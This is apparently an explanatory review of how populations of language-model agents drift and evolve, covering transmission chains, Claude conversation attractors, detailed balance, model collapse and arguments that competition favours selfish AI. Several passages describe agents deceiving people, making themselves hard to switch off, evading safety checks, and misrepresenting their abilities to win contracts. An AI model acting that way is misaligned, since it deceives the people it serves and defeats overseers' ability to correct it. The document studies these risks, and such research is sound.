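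Finding an attractor in every case is less impressive than it sounds, because toxicity and positivity have upper and lower limits. Random changes near a limit can only move a text inward, which is enough to make s less than 1. The attractor's strength is more informative. Fitting a straight line can also put an attractor where there are hardly any texts. In the Llama 3 chains, positivity ended up with two peaks. If half of all texts ended at −0.8 and half at +0.8, regardless of where they started, the method would report a perfect attractor at 0.

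Toxicity drifts most clearly in one direction in these chains. Its attractor is at the bottom of the scale, so nearly every text starts above it and becomes less toxic. Predicting how length will drift requires knowing both the starting text and the model.

### Newer models and other loops

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash. In one experiment, they started with a 195-word news article about library renovations and told each agent to pass the important parts on to the next. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps and tracked 26 details, such as names, dates and percentages.

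On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. The chains lost most of the others in the first 20 steps and then levelled off. Names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. Asking for a final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

The number of details could hardly have risen, because an agent that never sees a detail is unlikely to reinvent it. The levelling off means that some details must be much more likely to survive than others, at least once the text is short. If every detail were equally likely to disappear at each step, a loss fast enough to leave nine after 20 steps would leave almost none after 100.

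In other experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that texts with different levels of certainty and emotion moved toward the same moderately confident, unemotional style. People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

Loops that involve images also converge. In one experiment, a program drew a picture from a description, another described the picture, and the new description became the prompt for the next picture. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), Hintze and colleagues found that 700 such runs ended in just 12 visual motifs. But convergence depends on the task. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that repeatedly paraphrasing texts can make them more similar, while repeatedly negating them can make them less similar.

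### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In a conversation, each agent sees the whole exchange instead of only the latest text. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety, describes conversations between two copies of the model that had no task and were given instructions such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence, and then to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts that Anthropic analysed, an average of 96 times in each. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had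 not trained the model to behave this way.

How often interactions reached this state depended heavily on the setting. In automated safety tests, where Claude had a task or role, only about 13% reached it within 50 turns. When the copies could end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual content appeared.

Later Claude models end differently. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models:

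| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | exchange of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | exchange of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

Anthropic no longer found the bliss ending in any model from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Each model has a recognisable tendency, but a prediction based only on Opus 4 would have been wrong about how its successors' conversations end.

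*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Four models settled into spiritual bliss: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had found no such endings in the generation that includes Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Different definitions probably explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic counted long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a language model sort each conversation into six phases and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. A conversation that shrinks to a few symbols could meet their definition but not Anthropic's. The opening instructions also differed. Even so, the results from Gemini, DeepSeek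 and Qwen show that the tendency is not unique to Claude.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave models harmful scientific requests with a finished conversation still in their context. The five models that had room to improve gave safe answers more often than they did without the conversation, although the gain was marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, so the spiritual content may not be the reason for the gains.

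### How partners change the outcome

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They embedded each response and compared where the debates ended. Debates between copies of one model moved toward a region of embedding space typical of that model, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

The score that Ko and Geiping used to confirm that these regions are separate is not a real test, because it can never be less than 1, their threshold for separation. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's own responses, so two regions with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2.

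The models' habits are better evidence. In the debates, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model did. Anthropic independently found that the exchange itself was the main topic in half of Haiku 4.5's free conversations, so the tendency appears in two quite different settings.

When different models debated each other, their final responses were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Both also moved a long way in other directions. Perez and colleagues found a similar result in chains that alternated between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, where the attractor was often, but not always, between the two models' own attractors. Averaging the models' separate tendencies therefore gives only a rough guide to how they behave together.

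### Detailed balance

Knowing where a chain settles does not tell us whether it keeps circulating once it gets there. Imagine three towns, A, B and C, whose populations stay constant. Each year, as many people might move from A to B as from B to A, and likewise for the other pairs. Or 100 people might move from A to B, 100 from B to C and 100 from C to A, so that people move steadily around the loop. The first pattern, in which the flows between every pair cancel out, is called detailed balance.

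To apply this idea to texts, researchers treat repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, as *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) does. This means that the probabilities for the next text depend only on the current text and the instruction. Detailed balance then requires

π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g),

where P(g|f) is the probability that the model turns text f into text g, and π(f) is the share of time that the chain spends at f in the long run.

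Suppose a model turns A into B 30% of the time and B into A 10% of the time. The flows cancel only if the chain spends three times as long at B. We can then give every text a height, which physicists call a potential, so that

ln[P(g|f)/P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g).

B is lower than A by ln 3, or about 1.1. A chain that starts at a high text moves downward on average, then fluctuates among low texts without a net current. Going around a loop must return the chain to its original height, so the probabilities around the loop must multiply to the same result in both directions, which is simple to test.

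Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, measured these probabilities. In one task, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and had to produce another. Each of three models made about 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five valid words and nearly always ended at "ATTITUDE". Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and got stuck alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE". GPT-5 Nano produced 645, enough to test 140 loops of three words, and the products of the probabilities in the two directions around each loop agreed within measurement error.

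In a second task, several models proposed mathematical formulas to fit a set of data, each time starting from an earlier formula. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 steps between 7,484 formulas. They also built an equation that estimates a formula's height from features such as its complexity. About 70% of the frequent steps led to a formula with a lower estimated height. These steps were not necessarily improvements, because the models did not always favour the formulas that fitted the data best.

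### Is it a general law?

Song and colleagues conjecture that detailed balance holds universally for text generated by language models. They tested this on further tasks by comparing the measured probability ratios with the differences in height. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Because fitting the heights alone creates some correlation, they repeated the calculation with randomly scrambled destinations.

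| Task | Pairs of states | Correlation | After scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas that fit data | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Words with a letter sum of 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Numbers with a digit sum of 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Words with a letter sum divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Meaningless random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
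| Meaningless random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The evidence is strong for the formulas and fairly good for GPT-5 Nano's words. Two of the other high correlations come from only 7 and 15 pairs, and the result for words starting with S is not far above those for random strings.

The selection of pairs also favours the conjecture. The correlations include only pairs of words between which the model moved in both directions more than once. For GPT-5 Nano, these 329 pairs cover only about 7% of the 9,473 different moves it made between words. The calculation excludes one-way moves, which are the ones that would produce a current. Song and colleagues checked these separately and found most compatible with detailed balance, but the model had made most of them only once, so the check could not have revealed much.

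Some forms of repetition are compatible with detailed balance. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which repeated paraphrasing ended up alternating between two versions of a text. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent, so there is no net current. A regular cycle through three versions would violate detailed balance.

Conversations are harder to fit into this framework because a transcript only grows. It can never return to an earlier state, so the reverse probability is always zero. Researchers would have to define the state more loosely, for example as the topic of the latest message, and then check whether that topic is enough to predict the next one. Detailed balance between single words does not imply detailed balance between these looser states.

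### From a chain to a population

Two hundred conversations between copies of Claude are strong evidence about that model in that setting. But the conversations do not affect one another, so they are 200 repetitions of a two-agent experiment. In a larger population, agents read several sources and choose what to pass on, or a ranking system may choose for them. Most agents also have tasks, and having a task made the bliss state much rarer in Anthropic's safety tests.

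Fresh input can matter even more. Suppose models again close 20% of the gap to an attractor at 0.7 in each round, but new human-written texts averaging 0.2 then replace 30% of the collection. If x is the collection's average, the next average is

0.7 × (0.8x + 0.14) + 0.3 × 0.2.

The first 0.7 here is the share of texts that remain, and 0.14 is 20% of the attractor's value. The average settles at about 0.36, far below the attractor. If the new texts averaged 0.9 instead, the same models would settle at about 0.84, above the attractor. A forecast based on a chain experiment can therefore be wrong for a live platform such as Moltbook, where people keep supplying new topics and instructions, even if the experiment measured the pull correctly.

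## Copying the successful: does competition favour selfish agents?

In a transmission chain, each model passes on whatever text it receives. When AI systems compete, users drop those that perform badly and developers copy those that perform well, so a population can change even if no agent alters its behaviour. Some researchers argue that this selection predictably moves populations toward selfish agents and away from human interests.

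### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

"Selfish" describes what an agent does, whatever its motives. A selfish agent spreads its own information, such as its code or its habits, at the expense of others. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, although it has no plan to harm anyone.

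To support the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies give their agents different goals and limits, build new versions from old ones, and abandon products that fail.

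For the second premise, suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy it. Hendrycks also expects agents that deceive people, gain power or make themselves hard to switch off to earn more and be copied. He predicts that such traits will spread even if some developers build altruistic systems.

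One objection is that developers train models rather than breed them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". A chatbot does not leave more descendants by deceiving a user. Hendrycks's broad idea of retention partly answers this objection, because even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures and data that worked before. Operators can also copy a successful agent's instructions without retraining anything.

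### Pressure on firms and governments

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that does not require selfish AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to represent its citizens. These pressures reinforce one another, because companies can spend their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

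Hendrycks predicts that AI systems will become more selfish, while Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose influence. One sign of that loss would be a fall in the share of US economic output that goes to workers, which has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Average income could be a misleading measure, because in their milder scenario people grow richer while losing control over what the economy produces. In their more extreme scenario, people struggle to meet basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

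### The Price equation

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the formal basis for Lewontin's conditions. George Price derived it to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the average trait value of an agent's copies minus the agent's own value, and E means an average over all agents. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus w̄ times the average of z. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies.

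The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during copying, such as errors, deliberate corrections or a model's tendency to rewrite instructions in a certain way.

Suppose half of all agents cooperate (z = 1) and leave 0.9 copies each, while the other half do not (z = 0) and leave 1.1. The average number of copies is 1, and the covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero and the cooperative share falls from 50% to 45% in one generation. If each type keeps leaving the same number of copies, the share is about 12% after ten generations.

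Suppose operators correct a fraction c of the non-cooperators' copies, turning them into cooperators. Non-cooperators produce 55% of the next generation, so the second term is 0.55c. It cancels the loss of 0.05 when c is one eleventh, or about 9%. The cooperative share falls if operators correct less than this and rises if they correct more.

Correction also determines where the cooperative share settles. In this example, the two terms balance when that share is 5.5c. If 5% of copies are corrected, the share still falls from 50%, but only to 27.5%. If more than about 18% are corrected, cooperators take over completely.

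The Price equation holds for any population, whichever direction it changes in, so it cannot show that selfishness will spread. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires that selfish agents leave more copies and that correction is too weak to offset that advantage.

### Who controls the copying

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction), yet breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient by keeping aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. They consider AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and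 release.

They acknowledge that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, because an army could select them for lethality just as some breeders select dogs for fighting. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would become dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without supervision for many generations.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix. He argues that developers mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, so market pressure still acts on the AIs through those deliberate choices. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition can also replace the breeders. In the example above, a firm that pays to correct 9% of its copies might lose customers to a firm that corrects none, and the average correction rate would then fall.

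In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they warn that imperfect control favours systems that escape it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a safety check removes half of the selfish agents in each generation, except for those that can evade it, initially one in 1,000, which pass this ability to their copies. The ratio of evaders to other selfish agents doubles every generation, so after ten generations evaders make up about half of the selfish agents.

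Boudry and Friederich consider a version of this problem where an agent hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. But an agent can evade a check without intending to, if it happens to behave well only in the situations the check covers.

Boudry accepts that ecosystem scenarios are possible but denies that they describe current AI. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* notes that when developers evolve prompts or models today, people define the benchmarks and control each round of copying. Boudry is closer to Müller and colleagues on policy. They want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

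### Ten generations of a donation game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether selection for individual wealth drives out generosity. They used three models that newer ones have since replaced. In each run, 12 copies of one model each started with 10 units of a resource and played 12 rounds. Each round paired a donor with a recipient, who received twice what the donor gave up. All the agents gain if they all give, but each does better in the short run by keeping its units.

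No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never return the favour. Donors could still reward a good reputation, because they saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor. They also saw how much its partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote modified strategies of their own. The instructions told all agents to maximise their units and said that the best half would survive. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations, five times per model:

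| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Average change in donations per generation, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | rose in three runs, failed to develop in two | +4.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | varied, with several rises followed by crashes | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% |

The Claude runs show that selection for individual wealth does not always eliminate generosity. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. A plausible reason is that Claude agents gave less to recipients who had given little, so selfish agents received less.

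Changes during copying may also have contributed. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. These changes belong to the second term of the Price equation, and Vallinder and Hughes could not separate them from selection. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) raises the same difficulty. Simple programs can copy a successful strategy exactly, but language models adapt by reading and writing text, so their own tendencies also affect the outcome.

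How generously a group starts also seems to matter. First-generation donations averaged 44% and 47% in the two Claude runs that failed, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold below which a group cannot build up cooperation. This is plausible, but with only five runs, there is a one-in-ten chance that the two least generous starters would be the two that failed even if starting generosity made no difference.

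In another version, donors could also give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of a recipient's. This option helped more of the Claude groups prosper. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

### A market that rewards the wrong thing

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the control that the donation game lacked. In each run, 20 agents answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. A typical question was to find the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions they received.

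Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, so they needed 80% accuracy to break even. The other charged agents one unit for each token, or word fragment, they wrote, so they broke even at 100 tokens per question. When an agent went bankrupt, a program picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" to create the replacement's prompt.

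In the control, nothing cost or earned money. The program replaced two random agents per round with rewritten versions of other random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No market | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

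The agents could not have been scheming, because they never learned the payment rules or their own results. Prompts in the first market came to include advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while prompts in the second included "You are a silent calculator".

The control estimates the second term of the Price equation on its own. Rewriting alone may have raised accuracy, but the increase was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Selection in the token market was strong enough to push accuracy down instead. In the market with fines, rewriting may explain part of the improvement, but final accuracy was significantly higher than in the control.

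The agents' ancestry also suggests selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

Accuracy fell in the token market, although the market did not reward wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Biologists call these correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. The result complicates Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding, since people who control the copying can select for low token use and get useless answers as well.

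Boudry and Friederich also argue that customers can make competition favour safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The market with fines supports their argument, because competition raised accuracy when mistakes were costly.

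But customers cannot always check what they buy. Hendrycks points out that an AI system can spread merely by appearing useful. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its inner workings are opaque.

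### Imitating successful strategies

Populations can also evolve without bankruptcies if users copy one another. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses a standard rule for this, in which the probability of copying another individual's strategy is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

Δ is the other strategy's success minus one's own, and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, the chance of copying is 50% whatever the value of Δ, so only neutral drift remains. At β = 1, a strategy that earns one point more has a 73% chance of being copied, and at a very high β the better strategy is almost always copied. A shop imitates in much the same way when it adopts a more successful rival's pricing software.

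*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* set β to 1 for its simulated users, who could copy both the model and the general attitude of a more successful user's assistant. Newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. By contrast, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a bias toward cooperation survived selection. Language models wrote strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. The strategies competed in populations of 12 under a Moran process, which repeatedly copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its success, and removes another at random.

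The two studies used different games, selection rules and population sizes, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Population size alone could have a large effect. In a Moran process with 12 agents, a single newcomer with no advantage has an 8% chance of eventually taking over, and one that is consistently 10% more successful has a 13% chance. With 500 agents, the figures are 0.2% and 9%. Selection therefore has much more influence relative to luck in the larger population.

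Deceptive agents do not always win either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents running Kimi-K2 wrote programs that could read their opponents' code. The population began with equal numbers of cooperative agents, deceptive agents and agents that simply maximised their payoff. In one of the games, the Coin Game, the maximisers came to dominate.

### When selection goes round in circles

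In the example with cooperators and non-cooperators, each type had a fixed rate of success. In most games, success depends on what everyone else is doing. Game theorists often describe the result with the replicator equation,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

where xᵢ is the share of agents using strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's current payoff, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy spreads as long as it does better than average.

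In some games, the population settles into a stable state. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, exploiting the other player scores higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so exploiters take over. When drivers choose a side of the road, the more common choice is safer, so the population settles on whichever side more drivers use at the start.

The mix of strategies in rock-paper-scissors does not settle. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If 50% of agents play rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, the average payoffs are 0 for rock, +0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors, so paper spreads at the expense of scissors. Rock then meets more paper and declines. That leaves paper with fewer opponents it can beat and lets scissors recover, and later rock recovers too.

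If r, p and s are the three shares, the growth rates under the replicator equation are s − p for rock, r − s for paper and p − r for scissors. These rates add up to zero, so the product r × p × s stays constant and the shares keep cycling. From this starting point, each share moves between about 19% and 50%. Selection acts throughout, but each strategy's share averages one third over a full cycle.

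Repeated runs could mislead a researcher here. If ten runs all started with 50% rock, paper would spread at first in each one, which looks like directional drift. Only longer runs, or runs with different starting shares, would reveal the cycle.

If a win adds more to an agent's payoff than a loss subtracts, the cycle's swings shrink until all three strategies are equally common. If a loss subtracts more, the swings grow and each strategy comes close to disappearing in turn. In a finite population, chance can then eliminate one permanently. If rock dies out, scissors beats paper and takes over, so the final direction depends on which strategy disappears first.

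Cooperation can go through a similar cycle. Vallinder and Hughes explain that agents who give only to generous partners can keep out free riders, who take without giving. Once free riders are gone, agents who give to everyone do equally well, and neutral drift can make them common. Free riders can then return and exploit them. If selective givers spread again, the cycle restarts. The rises and crashes in the Gemini runs resemble part of such a cycle, but ten generations are too few to tell whether the pattern would repeat.

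Agents that do not adapt can interrupt this process. Han and colleagues review mathematical models in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation among the rest, although the benefit depends on the strength of selection. These agents cooperate even when it lowers their payoff, so someone has to keep them in the population when competition would otherwise remove them.

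## Learning only from one another: is loss of safety inevitable?

In the donation games and simulated markets, people wrote the rules that decided which agents survived. Some developers want groups of agents to improve without such help, by setting one another problems and learning from the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents cannot keep evolving in complete isolation and also stay safe.

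If the paper is right, the direction of drift is predictable for every isolated group, whatever model it uses. The paper supports this claim with a mathematical argument, an experiment and examples from Moltbook.

### The argument

Wang and colleagues start from a reference distribution, π*, which gives each possible text the probability it would have if agents behaved exactly as human safety standards require. Nobody could write this distribution down, but it serves as a fixed standard. They measure the loss of safety as

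D = Σ π*(z) ln[π*(z)/P(z)],

where P(z) is the probability that the agents produce text z. D is zero if the two distributions match, and it is large if the agents rarely produce texts that the standard calls for.

Each round has two steps:

1. The agents together produce N texts, and may filter them by their own criteria.
2. Every agent trains on these texts alone, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones.

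The group is isolated if the standard can influence its next state only through its current one.

Loss of safety can begin with sampling, because a rare behaviour can be missing from all N texts the agents learn from. Suppose one reply in 1,000 warns about a dangerous combination of drugs. The warning will be absent from a set of 1,000 samples about 37% of the time. The agents then have no example of it to learn from, so they may give the warning less often. If its probability halves, the chance that the warning is absent from the next 1,000 samples rises to 61%.

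D can rise whether harmful texts replace the lost ones or the agents stay within the safe texts but use an ever narrower range of them.

### What the proof establishes

The proof relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data cannot add information about its source. A photocopy of a photocopy cannot show more of the original than the first copy did. If Θ_t is the state of all agents in round t, then in an isolated group

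I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t),

where I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another.

The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so agents that copied themselves perfectly would lose nothing. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that the information "decreases monotonically with each iteration". Li, Sun and Deng (2026) apply the same inequality to self-training in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* and describe preservation as the best possible outcome. They expect some loss in practice because samples are finite and training is imperfect, which is plausible but does not follow from the inequality.

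An agent can also reveal what a standard requires without obeying it. An agent that always did the opposite of what the standard requires would reveal as much about it as one that always complied. Closed loops can even drift toward strictness. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts, and it became more critical until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it judged stayed the same.

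Behaviour can improve without new information, too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned sophisticated strategies from the rules of a game, without human data. The rules already determined which moves were best, but finding those moves took computation. Agents might similarly work out the consequences of safety principles they already have.

The main theorem begins with a group of agents that already falls short of the standard. The standard calls for some set of safe behaviours, but the agents produce these, and anything similar, no more than about once in N samples. Wang and colleagues then assume that the probability of such a behaviour shrinks on average whenever a round's samples contain nothing like it. They do not show that a group that starts out safe will ever reach this point.

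The theorem also omits the rounds in which the behaviour does appear, sometimes more often than its probability predicts. If the agents learn the frequencies in their samples exactly, the gains in those rounds balance the losses on average. This is neutral drift, which affects unsafe behaviours in the same way as safe ones.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a process eventually leaves only one text, and that each text's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. If 99% of a group's output is safe at the start, the last text has a 99% chance of being safe. Sampling alone therefore makes the group repetitive but doesn't push it toward harm. A filter could push the group toward either safe or unsafe texts.

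D still rises on average in this process, because it increases when a group's texts become less varied as well as when they become harmful. Suppose the standard divides its probability equally between two good ways to refuse a request. A harmless group that uses one of them 99% of the time and the other 1% has a D of 1.61. A group that gives a harmful answer half the time, and otherwise uses the two refusals equally, has a D of only 0.69.

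Wang and colleagues also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated physical system never decreases. They describe safety as a low-entropy state that decays without outside help. But computers draw power and give off heat, so they are not physically isolated. The entropy of text is also a different quantity. It measures how unpredictable the text is, and it can fall without outside influence. A group that repeats one sentence forever produces text with zero entropy, yet Wang and colleagues count such repetition as a form of decay.

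Despite these objections, a weaker claim holds. An isolated group cannot learn that human standards have changed, and it has no outside evidence to correct a mistake that all its members share. If every member has lost a safe behaviour, the group may never recover it. Self-training also gives no general guarantee of safety, and Wang and colleagues themselves write at one point that safety "cannot be presumed to be a conserved quantity". Whether safety falls, and how far, depends on what the agents learn from and what their training rewards.

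### Model collapse and the value of old data

The idea that rare behaviours disappear comes from research on model collapse, the deterioration of models that train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on text written by the previous generation. Later generations became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text and produced some passages that the original model would never have written. The deterioration was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

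In these experiments, most or all of the old data disappeared after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead kept the original data and every generated batch. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose from one generation to the next when new stories replaced the old ones, but not when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that prevented collapse did not have to come from people. With image models, accumulation slowed the deterioration but did not stop it.

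For linear regression, a simple statistical model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that accumulation keeps the error bounded. Three cases show why:

| Training data | Error added by generation i | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest batch | 1 unit | 100 units |
| Only generated data, in batches that grow each time | 1/i | 5.2 units |
| Original data and all later batches | 1/i² | 1.6 units |

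The first two totals grow without limit, although the second does so slowly. The third never exceeds 1.65.

Later work has refined this result. *Position* (2025), an essay on the meaning of "model collapse", points out that the share of original data falls toward zero as generated data accumulate, so avoiding collapse does not require a fixed share. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that some types of models collapse even when data accumulate. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. Keeping the original data is therefore a good defence against collapse, but it does not always work.

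In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, then retrained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. The single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Groups of four had the best average performance over the ten rounds, while groups of 16 started badly and improved. The groups were not fully isolated, because passages of original text served as prompts in every round and Hodel and West used original text to select the best version of each model.

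In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) consider which models learn from which. If model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains on A's output and a fixed archive, A collapses and its growing errors keep reaching B, which collapses too. A model avoids collapse only if it doesn't learn, even indirectly, from any model cut off from stable data. A model that never updates counts as a stable source, even if everything else in the group changes. The proofs cover regression and similar statistical methods, so they are only a guide to language models.

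All these studies measured accuracy or variety. An archive would protect safety in the same way only if it contained enough examples of safe behaviour.

### Twenty rounds with Qwen3-8B

To test their prediction, Wang and colleagues built two systems from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and ran each for 20 rounds. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both updated their weights, the numbers that determine a model's responses. In the second, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in memory.

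The safety test used 50 harmful requests, together with a standard method for getting around refusals. A separate test of truthfulness had 817 questions.
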